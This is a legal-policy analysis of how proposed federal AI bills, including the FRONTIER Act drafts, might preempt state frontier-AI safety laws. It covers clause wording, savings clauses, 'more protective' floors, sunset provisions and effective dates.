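Democrats will control the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, as Lau and colleagues report. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes but need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members to override him. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects pressure for legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. One reason it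 expects pressure is that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote.

The election has changed the bargaining over preemption more than anything else has. Jung (2026) argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise even though Republicans held the White House and Congress. Democrats, who are more sympathetic to state laws, now control both chambers, so companies that want federal law to bar stricter state rules will have to offer much more in return. Democrats can pass a bill in the House without offering preemption, but they may need to offer some to get the last four Senate votes or the president's signature.

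### The words that displace state law

Under *Murphy v. NCAA*, a preemption clause must regulate private parties, not merely forbid states to legislate. The FRONTIER Act is safer on this point than the 2025 moratorium because it puts duties on developers and frees them from other duties on the same subjects, although its clause also begins with what "no State" may do. A careful drafter would instead write the clause as a right of the developer.

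The wording of a preemption clause determines how much state law it displaces. The broadest common wording is "relating to." In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a clause like this in the airline statute stopped states from using their general consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, because the advertisements had a connection with fares. A clause on laws "relating to" AI development could therefore displace laws that don't mention AI.

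"Expressly regulates" is much narrower. Congress used it in the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email. A court checks whether the state law names the forbidden subject, so a clever legislature can often avoid preemption by regulating a closely related subject instead.

The June draft's phrase, "specifically regulating," falls somewhere in between. No existing preemption statute uses it, so nobody knows exactly what it means. Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording, as they have with comparable clauses.

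His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding to the federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California required slaughterhouses to immediately kill pigs that could not walk, though federal rules allowed holding them for inspection, and it banned the sale of meat from those pigs. The state argued that the ban regulated sales, not slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument because the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." If the Court had accepted it, any state could have regulated slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that disobeyed its rules.

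The case doesn't conflict with *Ross*, in which the Court let California ban pork from sows in tiny pens. Federal law covered slaughterhouses but not pens, so the Court had no preemption clause to apply.

Read this way, the June draft would have reached far beyond frontier laws, though a bill about catastrophes had little reason to do so. It defined development to include setting a model's training goals and evaluating it before release. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, along with Colorado's new law on automated decisions. It might also have displaced child safety laws for chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

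### One state law under eight clauses

The differences are easier to see with an example. Suppose a state passed this law:

> No developer may offer a frontier model in this state until an independent laboratory has tested how much the model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and the developer has sent the results to the state health department.

| Federal clause | Would the state law survive? | Reason |
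|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | No | It regulates AI models and singles them out |
| Laws "relating to" AI development | No | Testing before release has an obvious connection with development |
| Laws "specifically regulating" AI development (June draft) | No, for three years | The draft counts evaluation before release as development |
| Laws that "expressly regulate" AI development | Probably not as written | A version that regulated only sales might survive |
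| July FRONTIER Act | No | Outside evaluation and disclosure are both on its list |
| November FRONTIER Act | Yes, if it is "more protective" | It adds a test to the federal duties |
| MONITOR and SAFE | Probably | Neither preempts stronger state laws |
| Anthropic's October draft | Probably not | It overrides some state laws on outside evaluation |

Under the June draft, the state could try to save its law by banning the sale of untested models instead. That would probably fail after *National Meat*, because a developer could obey the ban only by testing the model before release.

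Read literally, the July FRONTIER Act would have a stranger result, overriding state paperwork rules that cost developers little while leaving states free to ban models. Suppose the state dropped the laboratory and the health department, and told developers to run the test themselves and not to release any model that failed. The bill's list would not cover that law, because it would involve no disclosure, outside audit or incident report. A developer could still argue that the ban obstructed the federal scheme or burdened interstate commerce too heavily, but Congress should not leave the costliest kind of state rule to those arguments.

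The word "new" is also ambiguous. The July clause would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. The sponsors plainly meant to displace the three existing laws, because their summary names them. But unless Congress deletes "new", a judge who relied on the text alone might decide that the word does not cover a duty California imposed in January 2026.

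The clause also protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, but the federal duties that replace state law apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that used a hundredth of that to train a model for designing viruses would have no duties under the bill, and no state could make it disclose its catastrophic risks or hire an auditor. Governor Newsom complained that SB 1047 missed small, specialized models, and this clause would stop states from covering them. Congress could avoid the gap by preempting a state duty only for developers that have the matching federal duty.

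### Savings clauses

A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal act leaves in force. The July FRONTIER Act preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, most rules for businesses that use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for a state's own purchases and use of AI. A family could still sue a developer for negligence, because negligence law applies to everyone.

Representative Fiefia's Utah bill, which the White House helped to defeat, would have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for chatbots that minors were likely to use. Such a savings clause would probably protect that requirement, but it would not protect the bill's requirements to publish a safety plan and report incidents.

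A savings clause can also protect less than it appears to. Under one such clause in federal law, meeting federal safety standards did not exempt carmakers from liability under state common law. Alexis Geier, who was hurt in a 1987 Honda, sued the company for not installing an airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected her claim 5–4 because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and her suit would have removed that choice. If a federal office approved a model's safeguards, a developer might use the same argument against a family that sued over them. Congress could prevent this by stating that federal approval sets a minimum and is no defense in court.

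### Who decides what is "more protective"?

Under a federal floor, someone has to compare each state law with the federal one to see which is stricter, a difficulty that a ceiling avoids. The comparison is easy when the laws differ only in a number. For example, a duty to report an incident within 24 hours is stricter than a duty to report it within 72 hours.

In most cases, it is harder to tell which law is more protective. Utah's bill would have allowed 15 days to report an incident, which is weaker than 72 hours, but it would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The answer depends on whether one compares the laws as a whole or provision by provision. A state might also require developers to publish complete test results on biological weapons, which would tell the public more about the danger but could also help someone make such a weapon.

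If Congress does not say who decides whether a state AI law protects people, courts will decide, which could take years and produce different answers in different parts of the country. Congress could instead give the decision to a federal agency, as it did for state laws on financial privacy. But the likely agency is the Commerce Department, which President Trump told in 2025 to list the state AI laws it considered "onerous." Given that assignment, the department might find that few state laws protect people.

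The third candidate is the state itself. Under the Clean Air Act, California decides whether its vehicle standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones, and the EPA can reject that judgment only if it is arbitrary. A frontier law could use the same method for one subject at a time:

> (a) A developer that reports an incident under this Act need not report it under state law unless the state law is more protective.
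>
> (b) A state law is more protective if a developer can comply with both laws and the state law requires reports sooner, in more detail or on more kinds of incident.
>
> (c) The state's attorney general may certify that a law meets this test. A court shall accept the certification unless it is unreasonable.

Paragraph (a) gives the right to the developer, which avoids the problem in *Murphy*. The test in (b) works because more reporting usually does little harm. A similar test would not work for a state ban on releasing model weights, which might prevent attacks but would also take the model away from people who use it for defense. For rules like that, Congress should decide whether states may act at all instead of asking a judge which choice is more protective.

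Even with a clear federal floor, state laws would remain nearly as varied as they are now unless the federal duties were strict enough to satisfy most states. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer a strict floor to a weak one, although few are likely to ask for a strict one.

### How long it lasts, and when it starts

The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Fiefia and 202 other state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, warning that the industry would "weaponize" the provision in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. Three years is a long time for this technology, since models took about one year to go from failing all of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks to completing most of them. The preemption would have blocked state laws throughout 2027 and 2028 and for most of 2029, when new evidence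 is likely to arrive fastest.

A temporary ban can also last past its deadline. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, then extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

An expiry date can still be useful, depending on what expires. Broadband Breakfast reports that in the June draft, the federal transparency and audit duties would have ended along with the preemption. If Congress failed to act in 2029, states would get their powers back, but the federal duties would disappear before most states had replaced them. It would be safer to let only the preemption expire. The federal duties would continue, states could add to them again, and companies that wanted the preemption back would have to persuade Congress to update the law. The July FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so its ceiling would last until Congress repealed it. The federal ceiling on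 cigarette warnings has lasted more than sixty years.

Starting dates matter just as much. If the July bill became law on March 1, 2027, its ban on state duties would apply that day, because the bill sets no later date. The government would have until late August 2027 to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and developers would not have to publish federal safety plans until March 2028. The strictest reviews would begin up to a year after the first verifier got a license, probably in the second half of 2028. In the meantime, California could not enforce its law, and the Illinois audits, due in 2028, might never begin.

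The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that supports the bill, has asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements are ready. Congress could do this with one sentence: "This section displaces a state duty only from the day on which developers must comply with the corresponding federal duty." If the Commerce Department fell behind schedule, the state laws would stay in force until it caught up.
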